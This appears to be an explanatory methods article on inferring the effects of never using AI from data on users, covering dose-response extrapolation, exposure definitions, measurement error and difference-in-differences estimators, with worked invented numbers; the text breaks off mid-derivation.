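# Extrapolating AI exposure dose-response curves down to zero exposure

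## Why the effect of never using AI has to be inferred

A dose-response curve shows how an outcome changes, on average, with the amount of something that people take in or come into contact with, such as a poison or tobacco smoke. Researchers who study how AI changes people would like to draw one too. The dose would be a measured amount of a person's own AI use, such as hours per week or total hours since the person started, and the outcome might be a score on a questionnaire about values. The point at zero matters most, because the effect of using AI is the difference between how people are now and how they would have been had they never used it. Researchers often have no data at that point. If their records cover only users, they have to extend the curve from the lowest recorded dose down to zero, and the records alone don't determine its shape over that range.

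A chatbot company's usage logs can show how outcomes change with the amount of use, but they include no non-users for comparison. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026), which proposes studying AI with the tools of environmental health research, likens this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from people who buy cigarettes. In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, a pioneer in the study of smoking and cancer, listed a dose-response relationship among the criteria for inferring a cause from observational data, but he was adding it to a comparison with non-smokers. He wrote that the steady rise of lung cancer deaths with cigarettes smoked per day "adds a very great deal to the simpler evidence" that smokers die at a higher rate than non-smokers (quoted in Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021, *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous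 Treatment*).

### Potential outcomes, levels and slopes

Each person has a score they would get if they used AI for 0 hours a week, a score they would get at 2 hours, and so on for every other dose. Statisticians call each of these scores a potential outcome and write Y(d) for the outcome at dose d. Only the outcome at the person's actual dose ever happens. The dose-response curve plots the average of Y(d) over everybody against d, showing what the average score would be if an experimenter could set the whole population to each dose.

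Callaway and colleagues distinguish two effects in a dose-response curve. The level effect of dose d is Y(d) − Y(0), the outcome at that dose minus the outcome with none. The slope effect is the change in outcome from a slightly higher dose (the derivative of Y at d, or the difference between neighbouring doses if doses come in steps). For a treatment that people either get or don't get, the two are the same, because the only possible increase is from none to some. When the dose varies, they can differ, even in sign. For example, a modest amount of a treatment might help everyone, while further amounts add nothing or undo part of the benefit. Every level effect is then positive, but the slope at higher doses is zero or negative.

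Comparing heavy users with light users can help estimate the slope but not the level effect, because neither group shows what happens without the treatment. *Two Margins in Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Yu, 2026) separates the two in the same way for treatments that reach different groups at different times. It estimates the level effect by comparing treated groups with groups still waiting for treatment, and the slope within the treated groups alone. Interpreting that slope as causal requires further assumptions, including a limit on selection on gains, which means people choosing their dose partly according to how strongly they respond to it. In Yu's example, on hydraulic fracturing, the comparison with the not-yet-treated groups failed a check on the period before treatment began, while the comparison within the treated groups passed. A researcher can therefore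 have a fairly credible estimate of the slope without a credible estimate of the level effect.

### Three groups of users and an empty stretch

Suppose a survey covers three equal-sized groups of people who use AI for 2, 6 and 10 hours a week. Everyone fills in a questionnaire that measures, from 0 to 100, how important personal success is to them. The groups' average scores are 51, 53 and 55, respectively.

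The three means lie exactly on a straight line:

score = 50 + 0.5 × hours per week

At zero hours the line gives 50. Someone at 10 hours averages 55, so 10 hours a week appears to add 5 points.

However, nobody in the survey uses AI for less than 2 hours a week. Of the 5 points that the straight line attributes to 10 hours of use, 4 come from the range between 2 and 10 hours, where there are respondents, and 1 comes from the range between 0 and 2, where there are none. The size of that last point depends on the assumption that the line stays straight below 2 hours. If using AI at all changes people, however little they use it (an any-use effect, which economists would call an extensive-margin effect), the average at zero could be 46, and 10 hours would add 9 points. If the first 2 hours do nothing, so that 2 hours is a threshold, the average at zero would be 51, and 10 hours would add 4.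 All these curves pass through the same three means. The effect for the group at 2 hours is even less certain, because all of it lies in the range with no respondents. It is 1 point on the straight line, 5 with the any-use effect and 0 with the threshold.

A bigger survey would not help. With a million respondents at 2, 6 and 10 hours, the researcher would know those three means to within a small fraction of a point but would have learned nothing more about the mean at zero hours.

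Even attributing the 4-point difference between 2 and 10 hours to AI assumes that the people at 10 hours would average 51 if they cut down to 2. They might not, because people who already cared a lot about personal success may have taken to AI more eagerly, in which case some of the difference existed before any of them used a chatbot. Data on users alone, however plentiful, cannot determine the total effect without assumptions of this sort.

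### Never using AI in a world that uses it

So far "never using AI" has referred only to a person's own use, which leaves out much of how AI reaches people. Parikh and colleagues insist that not using AI is different from not being exposed to it, and they borrow a distinction from air pollution research to separate the two. Researchers there distinguish the pollution in the shared air from the amount a given person takes in, which depends on where they go and what they do. For AI, personal exposure is a person's own deliberate use, such as asking a chatbot for health advice or writing with a language model. Ambient exposure is the AI influence that reaches people whether or not they choose to use it. Algorithms rank their search results, arrange their news feeds and score their credit applications, and an insurer may use one to rule on their claims. Parikh and colleagues give the example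 of a patient who reads a newspaper and uses no AI, but whose doctor relies on algorithmic diagnostic tools.

Some ambient exposure comes from institutions and some from other people. A friend who has talked a decision through with a chatbot passes on part of what it wrote, or a colleague's AI-drafted memo shapes what a meeting discusses. This indirect influence complicates the notation above, because Y(d) treats a person's outcome as depending only on their own dose. Parikh and colleagues point out that AI breaks that condition, since one person's personal exposure creates ambient exposure for others. They also concede that the line between personal and ambient exposure is blurry in places. Someone scrolling through a feed of health advice has chosen to look at it, but an algorithm determines what it contains.

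Accounting for ambient exposure splits the question "what has AI done to people's values?" into three, each with a different answer in the invented data.

The gradient among users is the observed change in score per extra hour of AI use, which is half a point here. It describes the people in the survey and requires no assumption about scores at zero exposure.

The own-abstention effect is the difference between a person's score at their actual dose and the score they would have had if they had never used AI and everyone else had behaved the same. If the line stays straight down to zero hours and the gradient is causal, the effect is 5 points for someone at 10 hours.

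The whole-society effect is the difference between current scores and what scores would be if nobody had used AI. If, for illustration, indirect influence has raised everyone's score by 2 points, including non-users', then a person who was the only one to abstain would still have gained those 2 points. If that person scored 50, they would have scored 48 had nobody used AI.

| Hours per week | Average now | Had this person alone never used AI | Had nobody used AI |
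|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 50 | 48 |
| 6 | 53 | 50 | 48 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 48 |

Averaged over the three groups, the own-abstention effect is 3 points and the whole-society effect is 5. Only the column of present averages is data. The 2 points of shared influence leave no trace in it: take them away from everybody and the means become 49, 51 and 53, with the same half point per hour between them. (Influence that reaches some users more than others is another matter, and can flatten the gradient.)

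### Why the problem is acute for values

In the 1980s, *Sick Individuals and Sick Populations*, by the epidemiologist Rose, described the extreme case, in which everyone in a population has the same exposure to a necessary cause of a disease. Studies that compare individuals within that population will miss the cause and pick up only what makes some people more susceptible. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's commentary on Rose's paper, gives the example of a population where everyone has smoked the same number of cigarettes over their lifetime. Researchers could not identify smoking as a cause of lung cancer without comparing that population with one that smoked less.

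AI use has not become that uniform, but it is spreading fast. YouGov surveyed 18,921 people in nine countries in August and September 2026 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026). Half of them deliberately use generative AI at least once a week, according to ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026), and in the six countries with earlier figures the share rose from 34% to 51% in a year. Ambient exposure is more common than deliberate use. Seven in ten had come across AI during the previous week in services they already used, most often search engines.

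Some Americans who count as non-users still read AI output. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use chatbots and 60% said they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. Even if every chatbot user reads the summaries, 11% of adults read them without using chatbots. That is about a fifth of chatbot non-users, and the true share is probably higher. A researcher who measured dose by chatbot use alone would record all these people's exposure as zero.

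About half of American adults (51%) don't use chatbots, but they differ from users in ways that matter for values. Pew Research Center's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) reports that 77% of adults aged 65 and over are non-users, compared with 34% of those under 30. Among non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, 54% worry about their personal information and 45% distrust of the answers. Someone who avoids chatbots over privacy concerns very likely had different values from the average user before chatbots existed, so their score is an unreliable estimate of what a user would have scored without AI.

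Young people who don't use AI are becoming rare. Centrum.cz's *Češi ve velkém objevují umělou inteligenci. Výrazně přibylo uživatelů i mezi seniory* (2026) reports, from official statistics, that more than 90% of Czechs aged 16 to 24 now use generative AI, compared with 17% of those over 65. The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI* (2026) reports that 95% of 1,054 British undergraduates surveyed in December 2025 used AI in some form, up from 66% in 2024. That leaves about fifty students to represent zero exposure, and we would want to know why they don't use AI.

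Randomly assigning people to use AI or not avoids self-selection, and it works well for measuring short-term effects. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, randomly assigned 200 American adults either to discuss a personal dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes or to read a fixed text about it. Compared with reading, the conversations shifted people's priorities toward personal interests and away from social ones by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. The difference had almost disappeared by the next task, which involved no AI. But an AI had also written the fixed text, so the experiment compares two ways of receiving AI output, and neither group had zero exposure. It also covers a single sitting, whereas Rahman and colleagues note that a person's broader ordering of values generally changes over years. Parikh and colleagues compare experiments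 of this type to studying diet by measuring one meal in a laboratory. Nobody has randomly assigned people to spend years without AI, and even people assigned to do so would still live among users. For now, researchers have to infer how several years of use affect someone's values mostly from people who chose how much AI to use.

### The order of work

Getting from data like the three means to a defensible figure takes several steps, and their order matters. The researcher first has to define zero, because "has never opened a chatbot" and "has had no contact with AI output" pick out different people and put the end of the curve in different places. The next step is to establish what the data on users identify, that is, fix to a single value given unlimited data and the stated assumptions. The researcher can then choose a curve for doses below the lowest observed one and check it against people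 with zero exposure, where such people exist and are reasonably comparable. Indirect influence has to be accounted for separately, since it can change the gradient as well as what the point at zero means. Some doubt about the curve usually remains, so the researcher works out the highest and lowest effects that the remaining assumptions permit, and reports that range along with the assumptions.

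## Defining zero and measuring the lowest doses

The number of people who count as non-users depends on which use a researcher asks about. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people rely on AI advisors, asked 121 participants how often they used AI for various purposes. Only one answered "never" for chatbots in general, but 15 did for asking a chatbot for advice on personal decisions, and 21 did for using AI for work or study.

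Which of these groups belongs at zero depends on how the researcher thinks AI changes people. If chatbots change values by advising people on their dilemmas, the dose should be hours of advice, and someone who spends ten hours a week having invoices translated has a dose of zero. If any contact with machine-written text matters, that person is a heavy user. Total hours can also hide effects that cancel out. In *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, overall frequency of use had almost no association with depressive symptoms. But students who used AI to search for information or translate reported slightly fewer symptoms, and those who used it for writing help, programming or companionship reported slightly more. These correlations are small and may not be causal. Still, if these uses do have opposite effects, the effect of giving up AI depends on what a person used it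 for, which total hours don't measure.

People don't notice some of their exposure to AI. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) covers a month of browsing by 900 American adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. In March 2025, 58% of them ran at least one Google search that returned an AI-written summary, while only 13% visited a chatbot or other generative AI site. If a study defines zero exposure as "no chatbots", then for many people it estimates the effect of adding a chatbot to a life that already includes AI summaries.

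The invented survey measures only deliberate use. If its three groups all see about the same number of search summaries, the 50 points at the end of the straight line estimates the average score of people who use no chatbot but still see summaries, not of people who see no AI text.

### The lowest dose in four AI studies

Published studies of how AI affects people often have a group labelled "control" or "baseline", or a condition numbered 0, but the people in it have usually used AI too.

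Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, drew dose-response curves from a randomised experiment. They changed a language model's style by adding a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to its internal activations. A multiplier set the vector's strength, from −1, which made the model's replies colder and more formal than normal, to +1, which made them the friendliest and most relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and asked them to talk with the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

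The model's appeal and people's attachment to it both peaked at a warmth multiplier of 0.5 and were lower at 1. At 0 the researchers added nothing to the model, so participants talked with ordinary Llama-3.1-70B, and they had as many conversations as everyone else. Zero therefore means no added warmth, not no AI, and the curve can't show what a month without the model would have done. Extrapolating from only the two higher settings would also have been misleading, because a straight line through the results at 0.5 and 1 would have wrongly predicted that the ordinary model was more appealing than either.

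A further 1,506 people had a single session, the smallest amount of AI in the study, and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Using this group as the reference changes one of the findings. Among people who talked for a month, those assigned to emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those assigned to political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But compared with the single-session group, the emotional talkers were no worse off, and the political talkers were somewhat better off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have taken the place of more beneficial ones, rather than harming people directly. They did not randomise people between the one-session and four-week studies, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

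The experiment by Rahman and colleagues on value priorities has a much smaller lowest dose. The 50 people in its comparison group read between 345 and 359 words of AI-written text, so the shift of 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations among the 150 who conversed is the effect of conversation beyond that of reading about a page of AI prose. The readers' priorities also moved a little between the first and second questionnaires, about a third as far as the conversation group's and in a different direction. The AI text may have caused this change, or writing advice and filling in a values questionnaire for the second time may have. A group that read nothing, or read a text by a human, would have helped to separate these explanations.

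*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had no zero-exposure group, which leaves even the direction of the effect open. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Even the "control" conditions, text and free choice of topic, involved using the chatbot. Average use was 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes.

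Loneliness fell slightly over the month across the whole sample, but participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier than those who spent less, after adjusting for initial loneliness. A little chatbot use may reduce loneliness, with more use reducing that benefit. Alternatively, chatbot use may increase loneliness at every dose, while something else, such as the season, made everyone less lonely that month. A typical participant would have been better off without the chatbot under the second explanation but not the first. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the overall fall to the chatbot, because they had no group without one. They also did not assign the amount of time above the five-minute minimum, so lonelier people may have chosen to talk for longer.

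The lowest use, about seven minutes a week, counts only the ChatGPT conversations that the study recorded. Before the study, almost half of the participants were already using ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and about a third were using other assistants, such as Gemini or Claude, more often than a few times a week. A participant whose recorded dose was close to zero could therefore have had years of practice with chatbots.

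A survey can include people who report no use. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues surveyed 20,847 adults in April and May 2025 for *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (JAMA Network Open, 2026). Their reference category was "never", which 11,338 people (54.4%) chose, and the next category, "once or twice", had 2,891. After adjustment for demographic differences, people who used AI every day scored 1.08 points higher on a 27-point scale of depressive symptoms than those who answered "never", and people who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher. Perlis and colleagues stress that depression could just as well lead people to use AI.

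Their headline figure, about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression among daily users, appears to use a different zero. It compares people who used AI daily with everyone else, and 7,357 of the 18,695 people in the second group (39%) used AI, but less than daily. If occasional use has any effect, this comparison does not give the effect of daily use compared with none.

Even people who answered "never" may have been exposed to AI. The survey took place a few weeks after the month in which 58% of Pew's panel received an AI search summary. If both percentages hold for American adults in general, at least 12% of adults were shown AI-written text that month but would have said they never use AI. The question was also in the present tense ("How often do you use..."), so someone who had used a chatbot every day for a year and then stopped could truthfully answer "never".

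### Stopping and never starting

Whether a former user belongs at zero depends on how long AI's effects last. Suppose that a share f of its past influence on a person fades every week, and that each hour of use adds one unit:

influence this week = (1 − f) × influence last week + hours this week

If f is 1, nothing carries over, so weekly hours are the right dose and a person who has stopped is in the same position as someone who never started. If f is 0, nothing fades, so lifetime hours are the right dose and a former user stays where they were when they stopped. For values in between, older hours count for less than recent ones.

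Suppose people who use AI 10 hours a week average 55 on an outcome measure and would have averaged 50 had they never used it. If half of AI's influence fades in six months, those who stop will average 52.5 six months later. A survey that records these former users as having zero exposure and compares them with people still using AI 10 hours a week will show an effect of 2.5 points, when the true effect is 5.

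The choice between weekly and lifetime hours matters even if nobody has stopped using AI. If all three groups in the invented survey started in the same week, lifetime hours are proportional to weekly hours and both lines reach 50 at zero, but if the groups started at different times, the two lines reach different values at zero.

| Hours per week | Average score | Lifetime hours if heavy users started first | Lifetime hours if light users started first |
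|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 100 (50 weeks) | 300 (150 weeks) |
| 6 | 53 | 600 (100 weeks) | 600 (100 weeks) |
| 10 | 55 | 1,100 (110 weeks) | 900 (90 weeks) |
| Score at zero on a straight line | | 50.6 | 49 |

In both lifetime columns the three averages again lie on a straight line, so the fit is no reason to prefer one measure of dose to another. But the effect for people at 10 hours a week is 4.4 points if heavy users started first, 6 if light users did, and 5 if only current hours matter. To choose between the measures, a researcher needs to know when people started and how quickly the effect fades.

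How long AI's effects last seems to depend on the outcome. The shift found by Rahman and colleagues had almost gone by the next task, which took people about six minutes. If AI had no other effect on values, even a measure of weekly hours would include use whose effect had already faded. But Rahman and colleagues also cite longer-lasting effects. In an experiment by Teng and colleagues, five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements changed them for two weeks. A 30-minute exercise without AI had an effect on people's value priorities that was still detectable four weeks later. Both interventions were designed to change people, unlike an ordinary request for help with a spreadsheet.

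In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the warm models' appeal relative to the cold ones fell over time, while attachment grew. People rated the warm models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 2 points a week, although most of the growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. After four weeks, people who had used a warm model were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one. Among people who had only a single session, the researchers found no such difference a month later.

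The difference in attachment between the four-week and single-session groups could come from repetition or from how recently people had talked to the model. The four-week group answered on the last day of their conversations, while the single-session group answered after a month without any. If repetition explains the difference, attachment builds up with use, which would favour a cumulative dose. A group that talked for four weeks and answered a month later would help distinguish these explanations.

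For outcomes that change slowly, such as how a person ranks their values, some effects of past use seem likely to persist after people stop, so a survey should keep "never used" and "used to" as separate categories. It should also ask when people started and, if they stopped, when and why. People who quit chatbots because they disliked what using them was doing to them are a poor guide to how other users would fare after quitting. Trials that ask users to abstain for a few weeks also measure the effect of stopping, rather than the effect of never having started.

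### What people would have done instead

A person who doesn't ask a chatbot about a job offer may ask a friend, search the web or decide alone, and each can affect what they end up caring about. The own-abstention effect compares using AI with whatever the person would have done otherwise, so Y(0), the score at zero dose, has no definite value until we specify that alternative.

Suppose people who use AI for 10 hours a week have an average score of 55. If they would otherwise have spent that time on career forums and averaged 52, the effect of using AI is 3 points. If they would have spent it with friends and averaged 49, the effect is 6 points, even though their chatbot conversations and current average are the same.

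Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, used browsing records from more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024 to estimate what ChatGPT replaced on home computers. To separate the effect of ChatGPT from whatever led people to adopt it, they used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict how useful a chatbot was likely to be to it. They then used that prediction to isolate the part of adoption that did not come from later events in people's lives. Adopters spent less time on search and news sites. Their total time on productive tasks, including time in ChatGPT, stayed about the same, while leisure's share of their browsing rose by about 30 percentage points.

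These estimates assume that households with different browsing habits in 2021 would have changed in the same way without ChatGPT, once demographics and broad types of browsing are taken into account. They also leave out phones. If they are roughly right, a household with zero exposure reads more news and browses less for fun than it would with ChatGPT. Any change in values from reading less news is therefore part of the effect of using AI, even if nothing a chatbot wrote had any influence.

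Researchers who want to measure that total effect have to let the comparison group spend the time as they like. If researchers want only the effect of the chatbot's words, they have to give the comparison group something similar to do, such as discussing the same dilemma with a person.

Chatbot use may also replace different activities at low and high doses. A person's first hour with a chatbot each week may replace a few web searches, and the tenth may replace an evening with friends. The half-point difference per hour between 2 and 10 hours would then partly reflect less time with friends, and the first two hours, for which the survey has no data, might have a much smaller effect. The activities that chatbots replace also change over time. In 2021 a web search returned a list of links, but today it often returns an AI summary, so giving up chatbots no longer means giving up AI-written answers.

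### How errors in the dose move the zero

Even a well-defined dose is measured with error, because people misremember their hours and logs miss some of them. Random errors in the outcome mostly make estimates less precise, but random errors in the dose also flatten the gradient and shift the estimated outcome at zero exposure.

Suppose the true weekly hours are 2, 6 and 10, and the survey records them with random errors that average zero and are unrelated to the true hours or the scores. The true hours have a variance of 10.7. If 60% of the variance in the recorded hours comes from the true hours, the recorded variance is 17.8 and the errors have a standard deviation of about 2.7 hours, which is not large for someone estimating how long they used a chatbot last week.

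The slope of a fitted line is the covariance of dose and score divided by the variance of the dose. Random errors leave the covariance as it was, because they are unrelated to the scores, but they increase the variance:

recorded slope = true slope × (true variance ÷ recorded variance) = 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3

The flatter line still passes through the average dose (6 hours) and the average score (53 points), so its value at zero rises from 50 to 53 − 0.3 × 6 = 51.2. The apparent effect of 10 hours falls from 5 points to 3. Surveying more people would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the error.

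A researcher who knows the size of the error can reverse the calculation. If only 60% of the variance in the invented survey's recorded hours were real, the measured slope of half a point per hour would correspond to a true slope of 0.83. The line would reach 48 at zero hours, and 10 hours would add 8.3 points. To make this correction, the researcher has to estimate the 60%, for instance by measuring the same people's use twice with methods whose errors are unrelated.

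Non-random errors have other consequences. The table shows what happens if everybody reports half of their hours, and what happens if everybody leaves out the same two hours.

| Recorded hours | Slope | Score at recorded zero | Apparent effect for people truly at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 50 | 5 |
| Random errors, 60% of variance real | 0.3 | 51.2 | 3 |
| Everyone reports half | 1.0 | 50 | 5 |
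| Everyone omits 2 hours | 0.5 | 51 | 4 |

If everyone reports half their true hours, the estimated slope doubles, but a recorded zero still means zero hours. If everyone leaves out two hours, the slope is unchanged, but a recorded zero means two hours of use. Unnoticed use has this second effect if it is about equally common at all doses and has the same effect per hour as deliberate use. If people who care about personal success exaggerate how much they use AI, the error is also related to the score, and the slope can come out too steep.

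Errors in measuring the dose also hide thresholds. Suppose that AI use has no effect below 4 hours a week, where the average score is 51, and that every hour above 4 adds a point. People at 2, 4 and 6 hours truly average 51, 51 and 53. Now suppose that each recorded group is an equal mix of people whose true use is the recorded dose, two hours less and two hours more. The group recorded at 4 hours then contains people at 2, 4 and 6, and averages 51.7. The group recorded at 6 contains people at 4, 6 and 8, and still averages 53. The recorded averages now rise between 2 and 4 hours, where the true averages are flat, and bend gently at 4 instead of turning sharply. A researcher who saw only the recorded averages would have little reason to suspect a threshold, and might extend the rise down toward zero.

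Misclassifying users similarly shrinks the estimated effect of any use. If non-users average 46 and people who use AI only a little average 50, the true jump is 4 points. Suppose a quarter of the recorded non-users actually use AI a little, and a quarter of the recorded light users don't use it at all. The two groups will then average 47 and 49, which halves the jump. Errors near zero also can't be purely random, because a true non-user can't report fewer than zero hours and so can only overstate their use. The simple correction for random error therefore fails near zero, where the researcher most needs it.

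### Self-reports and usage logs

Browsing logs can measure AI use without relying on people's memory. *Most people rarely use AI* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Emily McKinley and colleagues that collected up to 90 days of browsing history from 499 students and 455 members of the public. Visits to AI sites made up 1% of the students' browsing and 0.44% of the public's. Among the public, people's estimates of how often they used AI correlated only moderately with their browsing records.

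If the log were perfect and people's errors random, the share of real variance in their reports would be the square of the reports' correlation with the log. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that only a quarter of the variance was real, and the 60% in the example above would need a correlation of 0.77.

But McKinley's team could see only the Chrome browser, so a person who used ChatGPT every day through its phone app would have looked like a non-user. Part of the disagreement between the two measures must come from gaps like this. *Estimating measurement quality in digital trace data and surveys* (Cernat et al., 2024) compared three kinds of survey question about smartphone use with two log measures. The surveys and logs correlated very weakly. The logs were often, but not always, the better measure, and every method had substantial errors.

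A chatbot company's own records avoid the problem of phone apps but cover only that company's product. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) used donated ChatGPT logs, and 312 of the 408 donors (76.5%) said they also used another AI service more than once a month. A person with two hours in ChatGPT's records may have spent eight more with Claude. Even with a complete log, researchers have to choose a unit of exposure. Fang and colleagues counted minutes rather than messages because people who type may put several questions into one message, while people who speak tend to ask them one at a time.

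Surveys can cover use on every device and service, including use from before any log began. However, Blank and colleagues cite evidence that people may understate their use of AI because they think it looks bad, which would bias survey results. If some users answer "never" for this reason, they are counted as non-users and pull that group's average toward the users' average.

The two sources fail in different ways at zero, so they are more useful together. An empty log shows only that no use was recorded, and an answer of "never" may come from someone who has used AI but doesn't remember it, didn't recognise it or doesn't want to mention it. A researcher who has both sources can reserve the zero category for people with an empty log who also say that they have never used a chatbot, on any device, for any purpose. Comparing this group, which will be small, with everyone who answered "never"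 gives some idea of how much misclassified users shift the average at zero.

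## What comparisons among users can identify

The means of 51, 53 and 55 come from a single survey, so they combine any effect of AI use with differences that already existed between the groups. An earlier survey of the same people can partly separate the two. Suppose they had answered the same questionnaire a few years ago, before any of them had used AI. If the people now at 10 hours a week averaged 51 then, and those now at 2 hours averaged 49, half of today's 4-point difference existed before they used AI. Comparing how much each group has changed since then, rather than their current means, removes that half.

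Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To keep the numbers simple, suppose instead that all three groups averaged 49 in the earlier survey, so that they have since risen by 2, 4 and 6 points. Their own AI use need not explain all of that. People get older, the job market changes, and other people's AI use may rub off on them. Each group's change therefore has two parts:

change in score = change without their own AI use + effect of their own AI use

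The parallel-trends assumption is that, without AI, every group would have changed by the same amount on average. It can hold even if heavy users have always cared more about personal success than light users. It fails if heavy users were becoming more ambitious faster for some other reason, such as being at an earlier stage of their careers. If a fourth group that never used AI rose by 1 point, and the assumption holds for all four groups, then AI raised the three groups of users by 1, 3 and 5 points.

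A still earlier survey allows a partial check of the assumption. The assumption is more credible if the groups also changed by similar amounts between two surveys taken before they used AI, but this check often misses real differences. In Yu's simulations, it detected a small difference in trend between treated and untreated units 26% of the time with 500 units and 78% of the time with 2,000.

### Using people who barely use AI

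The invented survey has no fourth group. *Difference-in-Differences Estimators When No Unit Remains Untreated* (de Chaisemartin, Ciccia and colleagues, 2024) studies this situation, in which nobody is treated at first and then everybody is, in different amounts. A national minimum wage is a typical example, because it affects every region but has more effect where wages are low. The first measurement has to come before anybody is treated, or at least while everybody has the same dose, so a study that recruits people who already use chatbots to varying degrees doesn't qualify.

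The quantity they want to estimate is an average effect per unit of dose:

effect per hour = average of (score at actual dose − score at zero) ÷ average dose

If the invented curve is straight all the way down to zero, this figure is 3 points divided by 6 hours, or 0.5 points per hour. People who use AI more count for more in it. A researcher could instead average each person's own effect per hour, but for someone who uses AI for one minute a week, that means dividing by almost zero, and random variation in such people's scores would dominate the average.

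The same people are very useful for another purpose. De Chaisemartin and colleagues call them a quasi-untreated group, and they correspond to the near-zero users of the AI case. If a minute a week has practically no effect, the change in near-zero users' scores shows how everybody's scores would have changed without AI. The effect per hour is then

(average change of everybody − average change of near-zero users) ÷ average dose

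Suppose the invented survey also reached some people with very low doses, too few to affect the overall averages, and that their average change approached 1 point as their doses approached zero. The formula then gives (4 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.5, even though the data include no non-users.

This result requires parallel trends between near-zero users and everybody else. It also requires people's responses to be continuous at zero, meaning that the effect shrinks to zero as the dose does. An any-use effect violates continuity. Suppose that using a chatbot, however briefly, adds 4 points, and that scores would otherwise have fallen by 3. Near-zero users would still have risen by 1 point, and the formula would still give an average effect of 3 points. The true average would be 7, because the formula counts the 4 points that near-zero users gained from AI as part of the trend.

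A response that is continuous but very steep near zero causes nearly the same problem. If the shifts that Rahman and colleagues measured after one short conversation lasted, someone who used a chatbot for ten minutes a week would be a poor substitute for a non-user, and the researcher would need people who used one far less.

### Estimating the change at zero

Nobody in the data has a dose of exactly zero, so the researcher must estimate what the average change approaches as the dose approaches zero. De Chaisemartin and colleagues do this with a local linear regression. The researcher picks a cut-off, say one hour a week, and fits a straight line to the changes of people below it, giving the most weight to those closest to zero. The height of the line at zero is the estimated change without AI. The researcher then subtracts this from the average change across everyone and divides by the average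 dose to get the effect per hour.

This method also uses a straight line, but fits it only to people below the cut-off, across a short range that contains data. Raising the cut-off provides more people to fit the line to, but makes it more likely that the true curve bends within the range. De Chaisemartin and colleagues choose the cut-off that minimises the expected squared error, then adjust the confidence interval for the remaining bias.

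The method needs a lot of data. Halving its error takes a sample between five and six times as large, compared with four times for an ordinary average. In simulations, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 89% of the time with 100 units and 95% of the time with 2,500. De Chaisemartin and colleagues used the method to estimate how a change in trade policy toward China affected employment in 103 American industries, but the estimates were too noisy to rule out large effects. It worked better for a tax break that affected 2,954 counties, where it confirmed that the policy had raised employment. Some of its estimates were almost twice as large as those from a standard regression.

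Some AI surveys include people who might serve as a comparison group with very little exposure, such as those who answered "once or twice" in the survey by Perlis and colleagues. But parallel trends would have to hold for this group, and people who try a chatbot twice and lose interest may have been changing differently from people who go on to use one every day.

### Testing for near-zero users

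Whether a data set has near-zero users isn't always obvious. If the lowest dose is half an hour a week, it could be the bottom of a range that would reach zero in a larger sample, or there could be a real gap below it. De Chaisemartin and colleagues propose a test that uses only the two lowest doses:

T = lowest dose ÷ (second-lowest dose − lowest dose)

If doses run down to zero, the gap from zero to the lowest dose and the gap from the lowest dose to the next are random and typically about the same size. The first will be more than 19 times the second by chance only one time in twenty. If the ratio T is above 19, the researcher rejects, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that there are near-zero users.

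Suppose the two lightest users in a large survey report 0.5 and 0.52 hours. They are about a minute apart, while the lighter user is half an hour from zero, so T is 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25. In a large sample, the probability of a ratio at least that high by chance is 1 ÷ (1 + T), or about 4%, so the test rejects.

Neither of the real data sets failed the test. Among counties with any exposure to the tax break, the two lowest doses were 0.044 and 0.069, which gives a T of 1.77. For the industries, T was 6.15, with a p-value of 0.14. The industry result is weak reassurance because the least-exposed industry had a dose of 2 percentage points, against an average of 30. With so few industries, the test would also miss a modest gap.

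The test also assumes that doses vary continuously, but people tend to report their hours in round numbers. If the two lightest users both say "half an hour", the gap between them is zero and T is infinite, whatever their true use. Usage logs are more precise, but they miss use elsewhere, so the test could suggest there are near-zero users when there are none.

### Why any effect fits when the lowest dose is 2 hours

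Nobody in the original three groups is below 2 hours. For data like these, de Chaisemartin and colleagues prove that assuming parallel trends and continuity puts no limit on the average effect per hour. They do this by turning any explanation that fits the data into another that fits equally well but has a different effect.

Pick any number c. Leave everybody's potential scores at 2 hours and above as they are. Below 2 hours, lower them by an amount that grows steadily from nothing at 2 hours to 6c at zero, where 6 is the average dose:

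new score at dose d = old score at dose d − 6c × (2 − d) ÷ 2

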